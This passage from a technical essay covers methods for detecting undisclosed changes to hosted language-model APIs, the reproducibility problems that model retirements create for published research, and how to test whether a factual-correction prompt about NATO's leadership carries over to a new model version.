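Largely the same team later found a way to get similar sensitivity from text alone. The method, B3IT, uses prompts for which two first tokens are almost exactly tied. If their scores differ by $d$ and the temperature is $t$, the higher-scoring token's share of the probability is

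$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-d/t}}$$

Suppose two tokens have equal scores and an update raises one of them by 0.01. At a temperature of 1, that token's probability rises from 50 to 50.25 per cent, a change too small to notice. At a temperature of 0.01 it rises to 73 per cent, and at 0.001 to almost 100 per cent.

The program sends many very short prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeps those that produce more than one first token. It stores 50 answers to each of five of these prompts, and each later check needs three answers per prompt. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) report a score of 0.9 on altered open models, at $2.20 a year for hourly checks. Model Equality Testing scored 0.61 at the same price. For the same number of requests, five prompts with ten answers each also did better than one prompt with 50.

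In a live trial, the researchers checked 53 hosted models daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog confirms one of them, a redirect from a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to one with 14 billion.

B3IT requires control over the temperature and access to the first token the model generates, so it fails if the model reasons first and the API hides the reasoning. In a wider search limited to cheap hosted models, the researchers found usable prompts for about three quarters of the models. Customers of the strongest closed models may have less success, and the choice prompts that Miao and colleagues tested are probably a better starting point for them.

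### Small and partial changes

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tested whether a model's output reveals that a provider has replaced it with a quantised version. Classifiers trained to tell the two apart did no better than guessing, at about 50 per cent accuracy, although the same approach had separated entirely different models with about 98 per cent accuracy. Benchmarks didn't help much either. Llama 3 70B scored 78.2 per cent on MMLU, and its 8-bit version scored 77.8 per cent.

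Model Equality Testing rarely detected quantised versions of the smaller models. It worked better on larger ones, but when only a fifth of the answers came from the quantised version, it did no better than chance. Gao and colleagues had found that the test had good power to detect quantised models, so the result seems to depend on the models and the setup. B3IT suggests that small changes can be detected from text, provided that they affect every request. Changes that affect only some requests, such as Anthropic's routing fault in 2025, remain harder to detect.

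*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) addresses that problem for open models by running a local copy of the advertised model and calculating how surprising each returned answer is under it. Honest providers use different temperatures and other settings, which shift the whole batch of answers, so the program first finds the temperature that best centres the batch. It then counts the answers that are still more than three standard deviations too surprising and compares that count with the count under honest settings.

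When a tenth of 200 requests went to a substitute model, API-TAIL detected the substitution at least 69 per cent of the time in 13 of 16 settings. Its false-alarm rate was at most 6.9 per cent on 26 honest services. When the researchers adapted Model Equality Testing to tolerate the same honest settings, it never detected substitution at this rate. But when the answers were long, API-TAIL almost always missed one substitute, the previous version of the same model served by its own developer.

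API-TAIL can't be used on a closed model because nobody outside the company has the weights. The log-probability check that Cai and colleagues consider the strongest software method can't be used either, because it compares the API's values with those of a local copy. The rank-based uniformity test described in *DiFR* (2025) also needs a local model, which typically generates 100 answers per prompt for comparison. *Ventor-QTest* (2026) requires token probabilities from a trusted copy of the model, which closed providers seldom supply.

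| Method | What the API must return | Reference | Suitable for a closed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice prompts | Text | Stored answers | Yes |
| Model Equality Testing | Text | Stored answers | Yes |
| B3IT | Text, with the first token visible | Stored answers | If the customer can set the temperature |
| Log-probability tracking | Log-probabilities | Stored log-probabilities | If the API returns them |
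| Log-probability check against a local copy | Log-probabilities | Weights | No |
| Rank-based uniformity test | Text | Weights | No |
| API-TAIL | Text | Weights | No |

### Identifying the model that answers

If a test shows a change, asking the model to identify itself is an unreliable way to find out which model is now answering. *LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) reports that many models name the wrong developer, often because their training data included another model's output. SOLAR, an open model, identified itself as GPT-3. Only one of the 42 models in the study correctly stated its exact version.

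LLMmap sends a model eight questions chosen to distinguish it from others. They include questions about the model's origin, harmful requests that it should refuse, ethical questions and sentences that mix languages. A small neural network uses the answers to pick the most likely model. It was right more than 95 per cent of the time, even though the researchers varied the system prompts and sampling settings.

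LLMmap needs example answers from every model it should recognise, but not the models' weights. One version turns the answers into a vector and compares it with a stored list of vectors, so a researcher can add new models without retraining the network. Pasquini and colleagues designed it to ignore differences in settings, which makes it a poor detector of small updates. It is better suited to cases like Google's redirect of Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash, once someone has stored answers from both.

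### What the provider's own fingerprint shows

With each answer, OpenAI's older API returns a code called system_fingerprint that identifies the configuration that served the request. OpenAI told developers to treat a new code as a sign that the system had changed.

Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, collected 69,600 of these codes between March and May 2026, using the same prompt, settings and account throughout. The 6 August 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o returned 129 different codes, and the most common one appeared in only 10.2 per cent of its answers. The other five model names returned between 37 and 223 codes each.

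Ristea and Mavroudis conclude that even a dated snapshot doesn't identify one fixed system, so a later tester can't know whether a safety finding still applies to it. They call the missing property referential stability. Their evidence shows that the serving configuration varies, but they didn't test whether the answers varied with it. Many of the configuration codes may belong to servers that behave almost identically. This fits with log-probability tracking, which found no large change in the same snapshot in the second half of 2025, although the two studies' periods don't overlap.

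A new code is therefore weak evidence of a new model, and a researcher who raised an alarm at each new code would be raising alarms constantly. OpenAI has also deprecated the field and left it out of its newer API.

Ristea and Mavroudis see two better options. A provider could run the model in secure hardware that signs each answer and certifies which configuration produced it, but this requires the provider's cooperation. Outsiders can instead compare the model's behaviour over time. For this, Ristea and Mavroudis recommend publishing some test prompts so that other people can repeat the check, and keeping the rest private and replacing them regularly. If a provider tuned its service to the public prompts, the private ones could still reveal a change.

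### A monitoring routine

For the NATO correction, a workable routine could look like this:

1. On the first day, run the NATO test questions with and without the correction, and keep the complete records.
2. Collect 1,000 answers to each of five choice prompts. Spread the requests over several days and hours, so that the reference includes the service's ordinary variation.
3. A few days later, collect 50 new answers per prompt and run the test. Repeat this several times. If it raises alarms more often than it should, use a stricter threshold.
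4. Each week, collect another 50 answers per prompt and compare them with the original reference, using a threshold of about 0.001.
5. After an alarm, check the program's own code and settings, then collect a fresh sample the next day. Treat the change as real only if the second sample confirms it.
6. After a confirmed change, rerun the NATO questions with and without the correction, and compare the verdicts question by question with those from the first day.
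7. Start a new reference sample, but keep the old one.

At the prices that Miao and colleagues paid, the weekly checks would cost at most about $2.50 a year, and the reference would cost less than a dollar. Models that reason before answering would cost more. The choice prompts could miss a change that affects only questions about politics, so rerunning the NATO questions every month or two is worthwhile even without an alarm.

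Comparing each week's answers only with the previous week's would miss a slow drift. *MOSS* (2026), a system that uses a closed model to judge search results, keeps a permanent record of every run and compares the latest run with baselines from two time windows. A researcher could compare each week's answers with both the original reference answers and those from the past month.

### What an alarm leaves open

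An alarm doesn't identify its cause. A drop in "yes" answers from 62 to 55 per cent could mean that every request is going to a slightly different model, that one in six is going to a model that answers "yes" only 20 per cent of the time, or that the model has a new hidden instruction. Miao and colleagues' test sometimes raised an alarm when they changed settings but kept the same model. LLMmap may help to rule out a complete replacement, but only the provider can confirm what happened.

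An alarm also does not mean that the model has become worse. Gao and colleagues compared their distance with differences in accuracy on programming tasks and found only a moderate relationship ($R^2 = 0.39$). Some pairs of models gave very different answers but had similar accuracy, often because both were usually wrong in different ways. The fall in "yes" answers could be an improvement if "no" is correct.

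The absence of an alarm does not prove that a model's answers are good either. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026) notes that a model can become wrong while its answers stay the same. For example, if Rutte left office, a model that still named him as the officeholder would be wrong.

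## Keeping results reproducible and corrections working across versions

A researcher who detects a change usually can't go back to the old model. OpenAI will remove GPT-4o from its API on 14 January 2027, and from that day API customers won't be able to ask it who leads NATO. Whether others can still check a published result about the NATO correction depends on what they want to check.

### Three kinds of check

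| Aim | What it requires | After the model retires |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun the analysis | The stored answers and the code that scored them | Still possible |
| Repeat the experiment on the same model | The exact version, with the same prompts and settings | Impossible, unless the provider grants special access |
| Look for the same effect on another model | The prompts, the test questions and a clear statement of the effect | Still possible |

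Rerunning the analysis can reveal a scoring mistake, such as counting "Mark Rutte, who succeeded Jens Stoltenberg" as a failure, but not whether the stored answers were typical of the model. A rerun may also be impossible if a closed model did the grading. OpenAI retires GPT-4.1 on the same day as GPT-4o, so anyone who used it as a judge should store its verdicts along with the answers.

Testing another model checks whether a problem occurs more widely, while repeating the experiment on the same model checks the original result. If a bare statement about Rutte also spoils neighbouring answers on Gemini, the problem is probably common. If it doesn't, the original result may still have been correct for GPT-4o.

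The Association for Computing Machinery calls a result reproducible if a different team can obtain it with the original authors' materials, and replicable if that team can obtain it with materials it develops itself. Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025) explain in *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance* that reruns on commercial models often fit neither definition, because the team has the original code but a different model.

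Researchers first faced this problem on a large scale in March 2023, when OpenAI gave about three days' notice that it would shut down Codex, its family of programming models. After protests, it kept Codex available to researchers who applied for access. In May, OpenAI also removed an older version of GPT-3.5. La Malfa, Petrov and colleagues (2023) note in *Language-Models-as-a-Service* that anyone who doubted a result from that version could then judge it only by the stored data and the soundness of the method.

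### How much published work others can repeat

Angermeir and colleagues tried to repeat experiments from two software-engineering conferences held in 2024. Of 85 articles, 69 used OpenAI's models, and 18 of those seemed to come with complete code and data. Only five of the 18 ran. The team repeated each up to 30 times, within a budget of $500 per study. They reproduced two in part and none in full.

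One study reported that GPT-4 translated 79.9 per cent of Python programs correctly into other languages. In 15 new runs, the success rate never exceeded 56 per cent. The original study did not specify its version of GPT-4, so a different model could explain the gap, but so could a fault in either experiment. Another study used a Codex model for most of its tests, and nobody could rerun those.

A successful repetition can also be weak evidence. A prompt for finding security flaws had a published precision of 75.2 per cent, and precision in the new runs ranged from 50 to 82 per cent. The published figure lies within that range, but the range is so wide that many other figures would too.

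Retired models stopped or limited the work on about five of the 18 studies. Missing files affected six studies, and unrecorded software package versions also affected six. Keeping the old models online would therefore not have made most of these experiments reproducible.

In *Large Language Models for Software Engineering*, Siddiq, Islam-Gomes and colleagues (2025) checked 640 papers published between 2020 and 2025 for seven kinds of obstacle to reproduction. They read each paper and opened its code repository, but did not rerun the experiments.

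| Obstacle | Share of papers (%) |
|---|---|
| Restricted access or unclear licences | 35.9 |
| Missing or incomplete code | 35.5 |
| Missing version of a model, dataset or software package | 32.2 |
| None of the seven | 13.3 |

Missing versions became more common, affecting 41 per cent of the papers from 2025. The trend may partly reflect a change in the sample, since the papers from the last two years come mainly from three leading conferences. Still, the problem clearly extends to leading venues. Half of the 34 papers from 2025 whose materials had earned a conference quality badge left out a version.

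An earlier review, *Leak, Cheat, Repeat* (Balloccu, Schmidtová and colleagues, 2024), examined 212 papers that had tested the closed models GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 in the first year after ChatGPT's release. About 91 per cent gave their prompts and 53 per cent provided code, but only 40 per cent of the peer-reviewed papers and 23 per cent of the preprints reported the model version. For most of these papers, a reader could send the same prompts again but couldn't tell which model version had originally answered them.

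The largest count comes from medicine, in *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (2026). Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues used GPT-4o to extract model names from 61,077 abstracts, then looked up retirement dates for the 50 most common models. They found 8,931 mentions of these models in 5,242 papers, and 77.7 per cent were of commercial closed models. In 41.6 per cent of all mentions, the model's retirement date fell before the paper's publication or within two years after it. In 256 cases, the model had been retired before the paper appeared. For example, 57 of the 172 papers that mentioned Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out after its retirement.

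The figure of 41.6 per cent is already too low. GPT-4o, which accounts for 1,318 mentions, had no retirement date when Wolfrath and colleagues collected their data in July 2026. OpenAI has since set one, so every GPT-4o paper published since mid-January 2025 now belongs in the count, which probably raises the share to about half. These figures describe lost opportunities to repeat an experiment, but a paper about a retired model can still be correct.

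### Whether to study closed models at all

Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, argue that researchers should use a model with public weights whenever they can, and justify any exception. A downloaded model stays the same as long as somebody keeps the file, and researchers can run it on its own. A hosted service may add hidden instructions, filters or a calculator, so outsiders can't attribute its answers to the language model alone. For instance, if a hosted model names Rutte without being given a correction, the name may come from its weights or from the provider's system prompt.

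Michaelov and colleagues consider a closed model sufficient for showing that some system can do a task at all, or for producing a solution that people can verify without the model, such as a mathematical proof. Measuring a closed model's performance or comparing it with other models is reliable only in principle, because it requires stable versions, which providers don't fully guarantee. They want reviewers to treat unjustified conclusions from closed models as grounds for rejection. Balloccu and colleagues add that research done only on closed models mainly benefits the companies that sell them.

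The best argument for studying closed models is that hundreds of millions of people use them. If a chatbot gives patients bad advice, a test of some other model with public weights won't reveal it. Michaelov and colleagues accept this argument for research on how AI systems affect people, including research on harm. It also applies to anyone who has to correct a particular product. A company whose customers talk to GPT-4o needs to know how GPT-4o responds to the line about Rutte, even if the answer is useful for only a few months.

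The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Researchers need models that others can rerun to support general claims about how in-context correction works, but they have to test a product itself to support claims about it. Michaelov and colleagues suggest that researchers without their own hardware rent access to models with public weights, and say that this solves the problem of versions. But Gao and colleagues' survey showed that a hosted copy can answer differently from the published weights, so renting an open model is safe only if the researcher checks the host or can later rerun a sample on downloaded weights.

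A third proposal, from Michaelov and colleagues, is that providers let customers choose an exact version, keep old versions available long enough for most comparisons, and promise to do both. In their view, no provider does all of this. The main objection, raised by La Malfa and colleagues, is that old versions may have security holes that newer ones have closed, and criminals could keep exploiting them. Limiting access to approved researchers would reduce that risk, but fewer people could then audit the model. La Malfa and colleagues also suggest that researchers register their tests with the provider, which would run them at every update. This would give a continuous record without keeping old models online, but outsiders would have to trust the provider to report the results.

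### Planning an experiment that outlasts its model

Until providers offer more, researchers can do most of the work themselves.

1. Use a dated snapshot if there is one, and record the model name that the server returns as well as the one requested.
2. Record the date, the settings and the company that served the model.
3. Store every answer in full, including refusals and errors, before any program cleans or scores it.
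4. Keep prompts, corrections and test questions in files of your own.
5. Run the same test on a model whose weights you have downloaded.
6. Limit the claim to the version and the dates tested.

A complete record of one request could look like this:

```
Date: 20 November 2026, 14:05 UTC
Served by: OpenAI API
Model requested: gpt-4o-2024-08-06
Model returned: gpt-4o-2024-08-06
Settings: temperature 0, at most 50 output tokens
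System prompt: nato-line, version 3
Question: Who runs NATO?
Answer: Mark Rutte
Scored by: name search, version 2
Verdict: correct
```

The entry "version 3" is useful only if the researcher has kept the text of version 3. OpenAI planned to shut down its evaluation platform, where customers kept test questions and graders, and its stored prompts on 30 November 2026. It recommended moving the tests to Promptfoo, a separate testing tool.

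The downloaded model works as a control. If the NATO test gives a worse result on GPT-4o in December than in November, but the same result in both months on a local Llama model, the cause is probably not the researcher's code or test questions, since both models used them. Others can also rerun the test on the local model after GPT-4o is no longer available. But the local model can't replace GPT-4o. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), a study of open models as stand-ins for closed ones, found that detailed system prompts made different models' answers more alike, but that the models still differed in which parts of the input influenced those answers.

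Whether researchers send test questions through a website or an API can affect later comparisons. Balloccu and colleagues found that 90 of the 212 papers they analyzed had used ChatGPT's website, where OpenAI's terms allowed it to train on what users typed. At the time, OpenAI did not train on data sent through the API. They estimate that the 90 papers exposed about 4.7 million test items from 263 datasets. A later model trained on those items may score higher without being more capable. Because terms change, it helps to read them before sending the first request and to keep some questions unused for testing the next version.

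A suitable claim for step 6 would be "In November 2026, this line lowered the accuracy of gpt-4o-2024-08-06 on 200 out-of-scope questions by 7 percentage points." A general claim such as "in-context correction harms specificity" needs evidence from several models.

### How well prompts carry over to another model

When a provider retires a model, users have to decide whether to keep their prompts. The simplest plan for GPT-4o's users would be to change the model name to GPT-6 Luna and leave everything else alone. No study in this area has followed a single factual correction from one closed version to the next, but several have followed other prompts across versions.

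In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) had successive models grade how well a passage answers a search query, on a scale from 0 to 3. One prompt asks for the grade directly. The other asks the model to check the passage against a list of questions, and the grade is calculated from the results. The table shows how often the models gave exactly the same grade as human judges on queries from 2019.

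| Model | Direct prompt (%) | Question-list prompt (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 55.8 | 39.0 |
| GPT-5 mini | 35.6 | 45.1 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 45.0 | 52.6 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 46.7 | 52.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 46.8 | 52.1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 54.1 | 52.7 |

Moving from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini lowered the direct prompt's score by 20 points and raised the other prompt's by 6, so whether the newer model was the better judge depended on the prompt. For customers whose requests Google redirected from Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash, these averages would have changed little.

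A higher average score can hide new errors, though. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite did better than its predecessor with the direct prompt, but still got wrong 5.7 per cent of the cases that the older model had got right. Checking only the answers the new model seems unsure about won't reliably find such cases. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) compared several warning signs across five updates within model families and six benchmarks. The new model's confidence worked best on multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics, while comparing the two versions' probabilities worked best on harder mathematics and code. Closed models often don't return those probabilities, so their users have to rerun the whole test.

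These results also matter to anyone who uses a closed model as a grader. If the tested model and the grader change in the same month, the researcher can separate the two effects by having the new grader score the old model's stored answers.

Prompts from an automatic search are more likely to suit only one model, because the search keeps whatever works on that model. Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, searched for prompts that helped models solve chess puzzles. They gave the best prompt from each of seven models to seven other models. Of the 49 combinations, 31 did better than the plain starting prompt, 16 did worse and two matched it. The prompt with the largest gain on its own model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, made five of the other seven worse. A prompt found for a much weaker model, Jev 1.13,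 helped all seven, by 0.2 to 3.1 points.

Other studies give a similarly mixed picture.

- When Shi and colleagues moved prompts from DeepSeek-V3 to GPT-4.1 and a Llama model, most still helped, but usually by less. On one task, GPT-4.1 did worse than with the starting prompt.
- In *Surrogate Fidelity*, system prompts written for one model lowered another's accuracy by 1.4 points on average, in a test of 400 questions about whether one text follows from another.
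- *One Model, Many Modes* (2026) took ten prompts for creative writing from a small Qwen model to two much larger ones, and they made the answers more varied and original on both. Prompts from Llama and Mistral models gave the small Qwen model only about two thirds of the gain in variety that its own prompts did.
- *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) cut the worked examples in prompts down to the minimum that one model needed. The shortened prompts from a Gemma model worked on all five other models, but those from one Qwen model worked on none of them.

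The last result is a reason to be careful about trimming demonstrations to save tokens, because a prompt with just enough of them to work on GPT-4o may fail on GPT-6 Luna.

A prompt can also stop being useful because a newer model does just as well without it. *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore* (2025) tested a prompt that restricts how the model may reason. The prompt raised GPT-4o's score by 4 points over a simpler one that asked for step-by-step reasoning. GPT-5 solved 97 of 100 problems both with the restrictive prompt and with no special prompt. With only three errors left to correct, the test couldn't have shown much benefit, but the restrictive prompt added text without raising GPT-5's score.

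An old correction can also make a newer model's output worse. Angermeir and colleagues repeated a method for improving code summaries by adding information about the program's structure to the prompt. In the original study, the method had beaten a simpler prompt in three programming languages. On what was probably a newer version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, it still helped slightly with Java but made the summaries of Python and PHP worse.

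A plain statement that Rutte leads NATO will probably carry over to a new model better than most of these prompts, since nearly all recent models answer in line with a fact stated just before the question. Its side effects are harder to predict because they depend on which questions the new model applies it to.

### Moving the NATO correction to a new version

Most developers don't test for any of this. *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) searched the code-sharing site GitHub for changes that replaced a retired model and matched 5,139 of them to official retirements. An estimated 82 per cent of the replacements came after the old model had shut down. Only 8 per cent of the developers' notes mentioned a change to a prompt, and 4.5 per cent mentioned an evaluation or regression tests. Some developers surely tested without saying so, but the data also leave out programs that nobody repaired.

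Waiting until the shutdown not only interrupts the work but also makes it impossible to compare the new model with the old one. The researcher should therefore run four tests while both models are available, testing each with and without the correction. Suppose the results for the NATO line are as follows.

| Model | Correction | In-scope questions right (of 100) | Out-of-scope questions right (of 200) |
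|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No | 2 | 190 |
| GPT-4o | Yes | 97 | 176 |
| GPT-6 Luna | No | 98 | 194 |
| GPT-6 Luna | Yes | 99 | 183 |

Someone who tested only the corrected models would see scores rise from 97 to 99 and from 176 to 183, and would conclude that the line works even better on Luna. But the effect of a correction on the new model is the difference between that model's own two scores:

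$$\Delta_{\text{in}} = 99 - 98 = 1, \qquad \Delta_{\text{out}} = 183 - 194 = -11.$$

Luna already answers correctly about Rutte, so the line gains one correct answer and loses eleven. If that loss comes from breaking 12 out-of-scope answers and repairing one, McNemar's test gives p = 0.003, and the company should remove the line.

Other results would call for a different remedy. If Luna named Stoltenberg without the line and Rutte with it, and its other answers stayed the same, the company could keep the line unchanged. If the line had no effect or made answers to related questions worse, the company would have to look for the cause as if the correction were new.

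A company with hundreds of prompts needs a routine for moving them to a new model. *Prompt Migration* (2025) describes one used at Tursio, a software company. Its developers run a set of test tasks on the new model, rewrite the prompts that fail and repeat this until every task passes. They then run a second set based on the current workload and add any new failures to the first set. Their first migration took a couple of months, and the routine cut that to a couple of weeks. As with an automatic search, the second set should contain questions that nobody used while rewriting.

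*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends rerunning the tests after any version change, however minor, and staying on a fixed version in between. The first run on a new model should use the old prompts unchanged, because otherwise nobody can tell whether the model or the rewriting caused a difference. The settings may still need to change, since Kim found that some replacement models rejected the old limit on output length or any temperature other than the default.

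In about 8 per cent of the genuine replacements that Kim's coders examined, the program had hidden such an error from its users. One app for identifying dog breeds answered "Golden Retriever" to every photo after its model had shut down. A program that relies on a hosted model should report a failed request as a failure, and the test should include a few questions with different known answers, so that the same reply to every question can't pass.

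If the company removes the line about Rutte, it should keep the test questions for it. They take up almost no space, and the company will need most of them again when NATO appoints Rutte's successor.
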